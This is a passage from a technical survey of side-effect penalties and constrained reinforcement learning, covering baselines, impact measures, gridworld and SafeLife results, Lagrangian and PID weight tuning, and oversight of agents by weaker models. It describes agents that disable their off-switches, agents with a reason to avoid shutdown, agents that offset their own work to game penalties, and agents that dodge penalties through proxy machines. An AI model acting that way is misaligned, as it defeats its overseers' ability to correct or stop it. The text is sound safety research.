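A penalty below the threshold can still reduce failures if the agent has a more careful method available. Suppose this method takes extra time worth 0.1 and fails 0.2 percent of the time. Its expected score is 0.898 − 0.002P, compared with 0.99 − 0.01P for the fast method. The agent works fast when P is below 11.5 and carefully when P is between 11.5 and 449. Above 449 it does nothing, so a designer who sets P to 1,000 as a precaution gets no work from it.

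This inaction is a global minimum of cost, not merely a local one. Let θ be the probability that the agent attempts the task. With only the fast method and P = 150, the expected score is −0.51θ, which is highest at θ = 0. On the grid, the robot at 11 could reach the goal by accepting a detour, but here no other policy scores better than inaction. Better search therefore doesn't help, and the designer has to make failure less likely or change the objective.

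This is consistent with Massiani and colleagues' theorem that larger penalties do no harm. In the shelf example, some controllers did the task and never failed. Here, the only agent that never fails is one that always declines, so inaction is the solution under a strict ban as well as under a large penalty. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, if a safest policy exists, a low enough reward for violations makes the optimal policy the one most likely never to violate safety. When declining carries no risk, no policy can be safer than always declining.

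### Allowing some risk

When no controller is certain to be safe, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance and suggest a limit on risk instead. An ordinary penalty is a poor way to impose such a limit, because changing its size can make the optimal policy jump from one extreme to the other, as in Ramirez and colleagues' example. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, staying put earns nothing, while leaving earns 1 and leads to failure one step later, when rewards and penalties count for a tenth as much. The risk limit allows the agent to leave with a probability of at most 10 percent. With a penalty P instead, the optimal policy is to always leave if P is below 10 and never leave if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of leaving scores the same.

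Charging only for risk above the limit solves this. If θ is now the probability of leaving, and we ignore the discount, the objective is

θ − w × max(0, θ − 0.1)

For every weight w above 1, the best choice is exactly 10 percent. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a theorem of this kind, which requires the weight to be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best return would rise if the designer slightly relaxed the corresponding limit. In the example, that rate is 1.

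The sharp corner at the limit matters because if we square the excess instead, the best θ is always over the limit. It is 0.1 + 1/(2w), which is 15 percent for w = 10 and 10.5 percent for w = 100. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the constraint exactly only as the weight goes to infinity, and that only certain penalties with a corner can do so at a finite weight.

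A penalty on excess risk is harder to apply than a penalty on each failure. A single crash doesn't show whether the crash rate is above 10 percent, so the training algorithm has to estimate the rate from many runs. The limit also has to be achievable. If every policy exceeds it, raising the penalty's weight lowers every score without bound. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies growing penalties to the training of language models, recommends basing the limit on the costs of correct answers from an already trained model, so that at least one policy is known to meet it.

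## Penalties on side effects, and when doing nothing scores best

When an agent can score 0 by declining a task, a large enough penalty makes declining its best policy. Impact regularizers give almost every agent this option, because their baseline is usually the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing therefore incurs no penalty, while useful work nearly always incurs some.

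Lindner and colleagues write the general form as

reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, b is the baseline state, and d is a *deviation measure*, which gives the size of the difference between them.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase in the agent's path with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the agent can go around the vase, whereas it can't make the omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable weight λ, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette. A strict ban on irreversible actions would also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

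### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as the agent found it. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline and a measure that counts lost options, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat the sushi, which is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

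The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline creates a different problem, *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another grid, a vase moves along the belt and will break when it falls off the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Suppose the penalty for this is 2 per step and 15 steps remain. The agent ends with 50 − 30 = 20 if it leaves the vase in safety, but with about 48 if it collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt one step later to break. Five of the eight deviation measures in the experiment produced this behaviour.

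*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. It compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent in the example incurs the penalty of 2 once, when it lifts the vase, and would gain nothing by putting the vase back.

Sometimes, however, an agent should undo what it has done. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open on its way out, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty can count such delayed damage only by comparing two predicted futures, one in which the agent opens the door and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The agent therefore incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door,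 whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. With the inaction baseline, closing the door would avoid the penalty.

Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent should reverse the effects of the open door, which is only a means to the task, but leave the vase beside the belt intact, because that is the task's purpose. Neither baseline makes this distinction. The 2020 paper suggests using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, such as at each step when the vase is still intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore real damage. They add that some tasks have no finished state, and that an agent with rewards still to come has a reason to avoid being switched off. Naiff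 and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider allowing offsetting only within a limited time. Other people may have made plans around an older change, so reversing it could do more harm than leaving it.

Offsetting is a little like CARMEL's swinging between the corridor walls, since in both cases the machine reverses its own progress. CARMEL swung because its steering responded late, and driving more slowly would have reduced the swinging. The agent that returns the vase to the belt responds on time, and it scores higher by putting the vase back. A different baseline or task reward would help, but slowing the agent down or giving it a better planner wouldn't.

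Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless, but a car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that the stepwise baseline would not penalize such a car for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. A baseline such as "follow the road" would fix this, but the designer would have to write a new one for every kind of task.

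### Measuring the change

An obvious deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline b. Let R(s, x) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to state x, and let R be 0 if it cannot get there. The *unreachability* of the baseline is then 1 − R(s, b). This reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so it is the same whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred.

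*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

A second broken vase now adds to the penalty because it puts further states out of reach.

Turner and colleagues' measure, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return the agent could earn on it after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty for action a is

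λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

An accident such as breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer intended but failed to write down. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the intended one.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If the agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch, disabling the switch makes every auxiliary goal easier, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't discourage it. AUP's formula uses an absolute value, so it does penalise disabling the switch, but it also penalises improvements that the designer would welcome. Naiff and Goel point out that the formula measures only what the agent itself can do, so the agent may be able to avoid the penalty by building a second machine that gains power in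 its place.

The *future-task reward* in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper turns the penalty into a bonus. After the current task, the agent may have to do another one, which consists of reaching some randomly chosen state. Let Nᵢ be the number of steps it would need for future task i from where it is now, and Nᵢ′ the number it would need from the inaction baseline. If every action has a certain outcome, the bonus at each step is

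λ × (1 − γ) × average over tasks i of γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′)

At the end of a run, the factor 1 − γ becomes 1. Because of the maximum, the agent gains nothing by making a future task easier than it would have been anyway, so it has no reason to save the sushi for later. In a world without chance, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### A vase on a small grid

We can work through relative reachability by hand on a grid of six squares. The agent starts at S, the goal is at G, and a vase stands at V:

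```
S  V  G
.  .  .
```

The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour through the bottom row takes four moves. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 for each move, and loses nothing for staying put. We use the stepwise baseline and treat G as a square that the agent could leave again.

A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. There are five states with an intact vase, because the agent can't stand on V without breaking it, and six with a broken one. Let γ be 1 at first, so that R is 1 for every state the agent can still reach, however far away. Breaking the vase puts the five intact states out of reach, a deviation of 5/11, or about 0.45. Along the detour the agent can always go back, so the deviation is zero:

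direct route = 0.8 − 0.45λ

detour = 0.6

The agent takes the detour if λ is above 0.44, and no value is too large. But this version of the measure ignores every change the agent could reverse, even one that would take years to put right. With γ = 0.9, slow reversals count too, and so does ordinary movement. The agent's first step down from S takes it away from S and also one step farther from each of the six states with a broken vase, a deviation of 0.053. Adding up the deviations along each route gives

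direct route = 0.8 − 0.405λ

detour = 0.6 − 0.169λ

doing nothing = 0

The agent breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.85 and takes the detour if λ is between 0.85 and 3.5. Above 3.5 it stays at S.

### When inaction is the optimum

The same reasoning applies to any set of plans. If doing nothing scores 0, it is the best policy exactly when every plan satisfies

task reward ≤ λ × deviation

with both sides added up over the whole plan. The agent therefore works only as long as λ is below the largest ratio of reward to deviation that any plan offers. That ratio is 3.5 for the detour and 2.0 for the direct route. The order matters. If the harmful plan earns more reward and also has the higher ratio, the agent switches from harm to inaction as λ rises, and no value of λ selects the safe plan. Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant has this problem when the toxic reaction releases less waste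 per unit of product than the harmless one.

In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the limit on λ is exactly 1. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer earn anything on its auxiliary goals, which is the largest possible impact under AUP. The numerator of the AUP formula then equals the denominator, so the last step scores 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, the agent never reaches the goal, however few side effects that would have.

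Such limits are hard to avoid because they follow from removing the incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say an agent has this incentive if any policy scores higher than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero and only the side-effect term remains. They prove that the future-task reward with a baseline creates no such incentive in a world without chance, so doing nothing is an optimal policy whenever there is no task. A designer who wants an agent to leave the sushi alone needs this property, but it also means that only the task reward gets the agent to act. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar result from training, where a penalty without any reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

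The comparison with robotics is therefore only partly right. Khatib's repulsion is high near obstacles and zero farther away, so a robot can be at its goal without any penalty. An impact penalty instead grows with distance from the baseline, as Khatib's attraction grows with distance from the goal.

With the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for differences between its world and the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The penalty still applies after the agent has collected its reward, which is why the agent puts the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline starts from the agent's current situation at each step, so it discourages new changes but gives the agent no reason to undo earlier ones. The rescued vase therefore stays safe, and the front door stays open.

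When such a penalty keeps an agent in place, staying there may be the best plan or a trap. At λ = 5, the detour on the small grid scores −0.25 and the direct route −1.23, so staying at S is optimal. At λ = 2.5, the detour scores 0.18, but its first three moves lower the score by about 0.64 before the fourth brings the reward. An agent that looks no more than three moves ahead will therefore stay at S, although a better plan exists. This is a trap in the environment, like the one that caught the robot inside the U-shaped wall, and a longer planning horizon removes it.

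A short planning horizon can also cause damage. At λ = 1, the detour scores 0.43 and the direct route 0.39. An agent that looks only two or three moves ahead finds only the direct route, so it breaks the vase.

### Sensitive environments and better prediction

In environments that react strongly to small disturbances, almost any action has an enormous impact if it is measured in full detail. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which slightly changes the weather. That may delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born and the future changes.

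Lindner and colleagues conclude that an agent in such an environment will either do nothing or, if λ is small enough to let it act, have too little protection against real side effects. In the small grid, suppose that any activity adds c to the total deviation, whichever route the agent takes. The detour then scores 0.6 − (0.169 + c)λ. The agent still stops breaking the vase at λ = 0.85, because c affects both routes equally. But the value of λ at which it stops acting altogether falls from 3.5 to 0.6/(0.169 + c), which is 1.6 at c = 0.2 and 0.85 at c = 0.54. With any larger c, no penalty weight makes the agent take the detour.

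Better prediction makes the problem worse. An agent with a crude model doesn't foresee that its footsteps will alter next month's weather, so its estimate of c is close to zero and it takes the detour. An agent with an excellent model predicts the full effect and stays where it is. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor remedy, because it would also be worse at foreseeing that it will break something. Lindner and colleagues add that sensitivity matters only for actions an agent needs for many tasks, such as moving. A strong penalty on firing a weapon does little harm, even if the environment is highly sensitive to it.

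One possible remedy is to describe the world coarsely, so that the position of each air molecule doesn't count. Naiff and Goel argue against relying on this. Suppose an agent's actions unbalance the Earth very slightly, and this shifts the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Even a description coarse enough to include only planets would capture this change, and measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. The measure therefore has to include some account of what people care about, which designers hoped to avoid by using a general penalty.

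Lindner and colleagues favour another idea, from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. The agent would compare probabilities, averaged over all the disturbances it doesn't cause, instead of comparing the actual world with one particular do-nothing world. Next month's weather is uncertain whether or not the agent takes a walk, so the walk hardly changes the probabilities. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this.

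Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a reason to compare single occasions instead of averaging over them. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and it should not break the vase on the others. To do both, it has to compare the effects of its actions with what would have happened on that occasion without them, which an average over all occasions can't show. They see no clear way to make this comparison outside a simulator. The comparison also brings back the sensitivity to chance events that averaging would remove.

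### The gridworld experiments of 2018 to 2020

In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with several deviation measures and trained each agent for 10,000 episodes. Besides the sushi and vase grids, they used one in which a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push the box to the right or, on a slightly shorter route, into a corner where it would be permanently stuck. Neither push was fully reversible, since the agent ended up on the other side of the box. Agents with the unreachability measure therefore chose the shorter route into the corner under every baseline. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility measure took the safe route, and both measures passed all three tests when combined with the stepwise baseline.

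Turner and colleagues (2019) used five tests. The first three checked whether the agent avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off-switch, and the other two checked for offsetting and interference. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, and λ was 0.67. An agent with no penalty failed the first three. The full AUP agent, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid, passed all five.

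Changing one part of the design at a time showed what each part was for:

- With the starting state as the baseline, the agent interfered and also disabled its off-switch.
- With the inaction baseline, it offset its own work.
- With a penalty only for losses, it disabled the off-switch.

A version without a model also disabled the switch, because it compared only the next step and so underestimated the change. In the paper's calculation, if the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch should count as a change of 250, but a one-step comparison finds a change of only 1. This agent left the switch alone only when λ was greater than 1, and at those values no agent with this penalty would finish an ordinary task.

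In the same paper, a low discount factor led to a substantial penalty on ordinary movement, as it did on our small grid. But five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. This supports the idea that an accident tends to hinder many goals at once, though the evidence comes from a world with only a few dozen states.

The 2020 test of future tasks added two puzzles in which the agent had to collect coins and could trap boxes along the way. A simpler bonus, for being able to return to the starting state, prevented side effects only in a grid where the task required nothing irreversible. In the puzzles with two and three coins, agents with that bonus caused two and three side effects per run respectively, as many as agents with no bonus. The future-task reward with a baseline brought side effects and interference to zero wherever the computer had enough memory to calculate it exactly.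 The larger puzzle required too much memory, so a neural network estimated the reward, and the agent caused about one side effect per run instead of three.

Without a baseline, the agent with the exact reward took the sushi in every run. The agent with the network's estimate took it 0.64 times per run on average, and adding the baseline reduced this to 0.05.

For each of these agents, the researchers chose the largest weight at which it still earned the full task reward, or at least 90 percent of it when they used the network. This was sensible, since an idle agent is useless. But it removed every idle agent from the results, so the table of successes shows little about how wide the range of workable weights was. The 2018 experiments have the same limitation, because Krakovna and colleagues tuned λ for the best performance.

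### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on a much larger scale, using *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves among the cells and can create or destroy them. In the paper's tasks, the agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells in marked places or for removing red cells. Patterns of green cells stood in the way but did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the agent had disturbed the green cells, compared with how they would have developed without it.

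Such a world has billions of states, too many to give each its own value. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. It then learned the real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

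They compared the AUP agent with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty. In the easiest building task, the AUP agent caused 28 percent of the PPO agent's side effects. In a task with more green cells it caused 63 percent, but it earned less reward and took about 780 steps per run instead of 472. In the removal task it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. It did best in the most chaotic task, where some objects kept producing new cells at random, earning 111 percent of the PPO agent's reward with 39 percent of its side effects. In that task, an agent penalized for every change from the starting state usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

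The success in the chaotic task is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Lindner and colleagues' argument. A possible explanation is that one compressed number leaves out most of the details that chaos makes unpredictable. That number would also leave out any harm that doesn't affect it.

The researchers then varied the final value of λ in the easiest task. At 0.5, the agent became more cautious. When they raised λ further, to 1 and 5, the agent stopped moving entirely.

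It is less clear here than in the gridworlds why the agent stopped. Inaction was optimal if even the most careful way of building grey cells brought more penalty than reward. The paper's appendix suggests instead that if λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and chooses inaction to escape the penalty, which is why λ rose gradually in the main runs. In that case, the agent would have been stuck in a local optimum during training. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but rescoring the policy learned at λ = 0.1 with λ set to 1 could help. That policy caused few side effects and earned nearly as much reward as the PPO agent. If it still scored above zero, the motionless agent had missed a better policy.

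### Tests since 2025

Few later experiments test this kind of penalty, and their grids are still small. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiments on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a valuable water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent had to reach a goal on a 35-square grid containing vats, some with a person trapped inside. The penalty was a form of AUP that counted only losses and used the stepwise baseline.

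In one layout, the occupied vat stood on the shortest path. An agent with only the task reward smashed it in passing, freeing the person in 98.7 percent of runs. With the penalty added, the agent almost always left the vat intact and freed the person in only 0.3 percent of runs. The first agent's rescues were a by-product of taking the shortest path, since it hardly ever rescued anyone when that required a detour. But the penalty was the same whether the agent smashed an empty vat or smashed one to save a life.

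Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the other person's prospects, which they estimated by applying the agent's own auxiliary value functions to that person's position. The rescue rate rose to 99.8 percent, and the agent still avoided smashing vats in layouts where nobody was trapped. As with the chemical plant, the solution was to change what the objective measured. A smaller penalty weight could have led the agent to smash the vat again, but it would have smashed empty vats too.

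*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures are still limited to simple settings because the agent must observe the state of its world, which is impossible in open-ended settings. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mainly looked for side effects when evaluating language-model agents, rather than penalising those effects in training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline action but extends it from value functions to arbitrary scores, and adjusts λ while the agent is running.

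## Choosing and adjusting the penalty weight

A penalty weight that is too low doesn't prevent damage, and one that is too high can make the agent stop moving, as happened with the SafeLife agent. For some sets of plans, no weight in between makes the agent careful.

Suppose an agent has three plans. The reckless plan earns a reward of 1 and causes a deviation of 1 from the baseline. The careful plan earns 0.9 and causes a deviation of 0.5. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. With a penalty weight λ, the totals are

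reckless = 1 − λ

careful = 0.9 − 0.5λ

inaction = 0

The agent chooses the reckless plan if the penalty weight λ is below 0.2, the careful plan if it is between 0.2 and 1.8, and inaction if it is above 1.8. The highest workable weight is nine times the lowest, so a rough guess has a good chance of working.

The careful plan might instead cause a deviation of 0.95, for example because most of the change comes from the task itself. It would then beat the reckless plan only if λ is above 2, and beat inaction only if λ is below about 0.95. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent switches directly from the reckless plan to inaction as λ rises past 1.

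We can see why by plotting each plan as a point, with deviation on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical. Inaction is at (0, 0) and the reckless plan at (1, 1). A weighted sum can favour the careful plan only if its point lies above the straight line between those two. The line's height equals the deviation, so the careful plan, with a reward of 0.9, is well above the line at a deviation of 0.5 but just below it at 0.95. No weight worked for Ramirez and colleagues' curve, whose lowest points were both at its ends, for the same reason.

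If the careful plan causes a deviation d, the workable weights run from 0.1/(1 − d) to 0.9/d. The range is 0.5 to 1.125 at d = 0.8, but only 0.91 to 1.01 at d = 0.89. At d = 0.9 the only weight left is 1, where all three plans tie.

### Searching for a weight

One way to choose the penalty weight λ is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warned that this "does not seem especially safe". A designer might lower the weight a million times while the agent still does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues add that a search with a fixed step size might always skip the safe range, and that other common tuning procedures have the same weakness.

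With d = 0.89, a designer who starts at λ = 3 and lowers it by 0.3 at a time sees an idle agent at 1.2 and a reckless one at 0.9. Halving the gap twice would help, because the agent is idle at 1.05 and careful at 0.975. But the designer learns that the safe range lies between 0.9 and 1.2 only after the agent has been reckless once. That is acceptable in a simulator, but it may not be with a powerful system in the real world.

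Armstrong and Levinstein saw a more basic problem, which is that there may be no safe range of penalty weights. If people can tell that an AI has done something, they may report and discuss it, and the news may affect economic policy or the later development of AI. A penalty that covers such effects leaves the AI with a choice between doing nothing and having a large impact.

Their solution was to exempt the effects the designer wants. In one example, a laser can deflect an asteroid heading for Earth if it is given the right x and y coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the Earth is a large impact. So the designers build two AIs, one for each coordinate, and each measures its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss anyway, so supplying the correct coordinate has almost no measured impact. Both AIs supply their coordinates, and the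 laser hits. The scheme works only if neither AI can observe that the other is running, which makes it hard to extend to robots that move around. Designers must also know in advance which large effect they want.

### Limits on the average and limits on every run

A designer can also set a limit on deviation instead of a penalty weight. If the careful plan's deviation is still 0.95, a limit of 0.95 that applies to every run rules out the reckless plan and leaves the careful plan as the best remaining one.

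If the limit applies to the average over many runs, the agent can earn more reward by being reckless in 95 percent of runs and idle in the rest. Its average deviation is then exactly 0.95, which meets the limit, and its average reward is also 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the careful plan.

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses limits on averages, partly because they are mathematically convenient. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof that, in principle, some penalty weight gives the same best score as the limit. In our example that weight is 1, but every mixture of recklessness and inaction then gets the same score, so the weight doesn't determine how often the agent should be reckless.

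A method that controls the average cost can also have some very bad runs. *Saute RL* (2022) compares methods on a simulated driving task called Car Goal. A method that controls the average had a mean safety cost of 13.7, but the worst 1 percent of its runs had costs of 83 or more. The paper's method adds the agent's remaining safety allowance to its state, so the agent can act differently once it has used up the allowance. Its mean safety cost was 0.2, and at least 99 percent of runs had no cost. Task performance was similar.

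### Letting the training set the weight

In *Lagrangian training*, the designer chooses a limit and the training algorithm adjusts λ, which then serves as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent learns to maximise reward − λ × cost. After each round of practice, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit:

new λ = λ + η × (cost − limit), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, which rises while the agent exceeds its safety budget and can fall once the agent is safely under it.

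Suppose we apply this rule to the three plans, with a limit of 0.95 and η = 0.1, and in each round the agent follows the best plan for the current λ. Each reckless round raises λ by 0.005, and each idle round lowers it by 0.095. The agent therefore repeats a cycle of 19 reckless rounds and one idle round. It meets the limit on average by alternating between two plans the designer wouldn't want.

Real learners change their policies gradually, which causes swings of another kind. Imagine a learner with a cost limit of 25 that needs λ = 2 to hold its cost steady. In each round the cost falls by 10 × (λ − 2), or rises if λ is below 2, and then λ changes by 0.1 × (cost − 25):

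| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 35 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| λ | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In round 2 the cost is exactly at the limit, but λ is at its highest because it has added up the earlier violations, so the cost keeps falling to 15. When λ returns to 2, the cost is well under the limit, so λ keeps falling and the cost rises again. Round 6 is the same as round 0, so the cycle repeats forever.

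In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found this pattern in simulated robots, with λ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They identified it as a known fault of *integral control*, in which a controller responds only to the running total of past errors.

Lagrangian training corrects late, as CARMEL's steering did, but it swings from one policy to another rather than within a single run. Stopping the training ends the swings, but depending on the timing, the final policy may be too cautious or may violate the constraint. Changing λ much more slowly than the policy is the counterpart of driving CARMEL more slowly, and proofs that Lagrangian training converges rely on it. But as Stooke and colleagues point out, it can mean many rounds of violations before the penalty takes full effect.

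### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues borrowed a standard remedy from control engineering, the *PID controller*, which adds two terms to the running total:

λ = K_P × excess + K_I × running total of excess + K_D × latest rise in cost

The excess is the cost minus the limit, and λ is again never below zero. The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it doesn't slow improvement.

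In the table's example, if we add a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 and leave the running total unchanged, the cost goes 35, 30, 22.5, 21.3, 24.4, 26.6, 26.1, and the swings die out. With K_P above 0.15, the proportional term overshoots and the swings grow. The running total is still needed, because without it λ would be positive only while a violation continued. With K_P = 0.05 alone, λ would stay at 2 only if the cost stayed 40 above the limit. *SPPID* (2026), which analyses PID control for constrained optimisation in general, also requires the strength of the integral term to be above zero.

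Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. In one task, a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons. With only an integral term (K_I = 0.01), its costs oscillated when the cost limit was 50, 100, 150 or 200. Adding a proportional term (K_P = 1) damped the oscillations at all four limits.

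Raising K_I alone also reduced and eventually removed the oscillations, presumably because λ then corrected the cost before it drifted far. But the robot earned less reward. In the button task with K_I = 0.1, the weight jumped between its extremes, so in many rounds the robot learned almost nothing about its task. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the reward stayed high. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training whenever K_I was below 0.1.

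### Later evidence on stability

Later work supports the diagnosis but makes PID control look less dependable. Spoor and colleagues carried out 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. They first trained agents at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 and recorded the rewards and costs. The weight that met a given limit differed between tasks, and results at the same weight varied widely between runs. In the Circle task, they chose the weight at which the smoothed cost curve crossed a limit of 25. Agents trained with that weight had an average cost of 4.75, so they were far more cautious than intended.

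Spoor and colleagues also compared the best fixed weight with the basic update and a PID update. None was consistently best across tasks, or across different limits on the same task. Even methods that met the limit on average produced some training runs that exceeded it, so they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. They tested PID control with only one setting, which had no derivative term, so their results can't show how well a carefully tuned version would do.

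Tuning gets harder with more than one limit. *LOCU* (2026) tests a PID method on a task with several limits that interact through a single policy. Only a narrow set of gains, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that oscillation also gets worse when a neural network sets a separate λ for every state. To counter this, the paper adds a term that responds to a violation immediately, much as a proportional term does.

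Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, address the delay in two ways. Their algorithm starts with a limit equal to the agent's present cost and lowers it smoothly to the real one, so λ doesn't have to react to a huge violation at the start. It also estimates how the cost is drifting as the policy changes and corrects for the drift before it builds up. On a simulated racing-car task with the PPO algorithm, agents violated the limit during 81 percent of training with the basic update, 72 percent with PID control and 47 percent with the new method. With DDPG instead of PPO, the figures were 71, 72 and 68 percent. The improvement therefore depends heavily on the learning algorithm, and even with the new method, agents were over the limit for about half of training or more.

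Theory gives a stability condition similar to CARMEL's. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for a fixed policy, the mathematically best λ is zero if the cost is below the limit and as large as allowed if the cost is above it. Their method makes λ change smoothly instead of jumping between these values. λ can also start to rise before the average cost reaches the limit if the runs with the highest rewards have high costs.

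They then prove that training settles, even with delayed updates, if

(change in policy per unit of λ) × (change in λ per unit of policy) < 1

An error must shrink each time it goes round the loop, as CARMEL's heading errors had to. The proof covers small problems in which the algorithm stores the policy as a table and receives a bonus for randomness. Making λ respond more weakly helps errors shrink, but loosens the bound on how far the final policy may exceed its limit.

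Lagrangian training doesn't always oscillate noticeably. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) uses the basic update to train a ride-hailing system in which a violation means poor service. In a representative city-scale run, λ started near zero, rose while violations were frequent, and settled in a narrow band, even though demand varied over the day. A designer may therefore benefit from trying the basic update first and plotting λ during training before adding terms that also need tuning.

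### Adjusting the weight while the agent runs

The same kind of update can control an agent after training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, applies it to AI agents supervised by weaker models, in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight.

At each step the agent has several possible actions, one of which is a conservative fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a human. The agent gives each action a utility score, and a group of overseers score the actions too. The penalty for an action is

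penalty = Σ |overseer's score for the action − same overseer's score for the fallback|

This is the formula of attainable utility preservation with the overseers' scores in place of the returns on auxiliary goals. An overseer can be a smaller language model or any other program that produces a number, so nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve in every possible future. The agent takes the action with the highest utility − λ × penalty. The system then observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

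new λ = λ + η × (loss − target)

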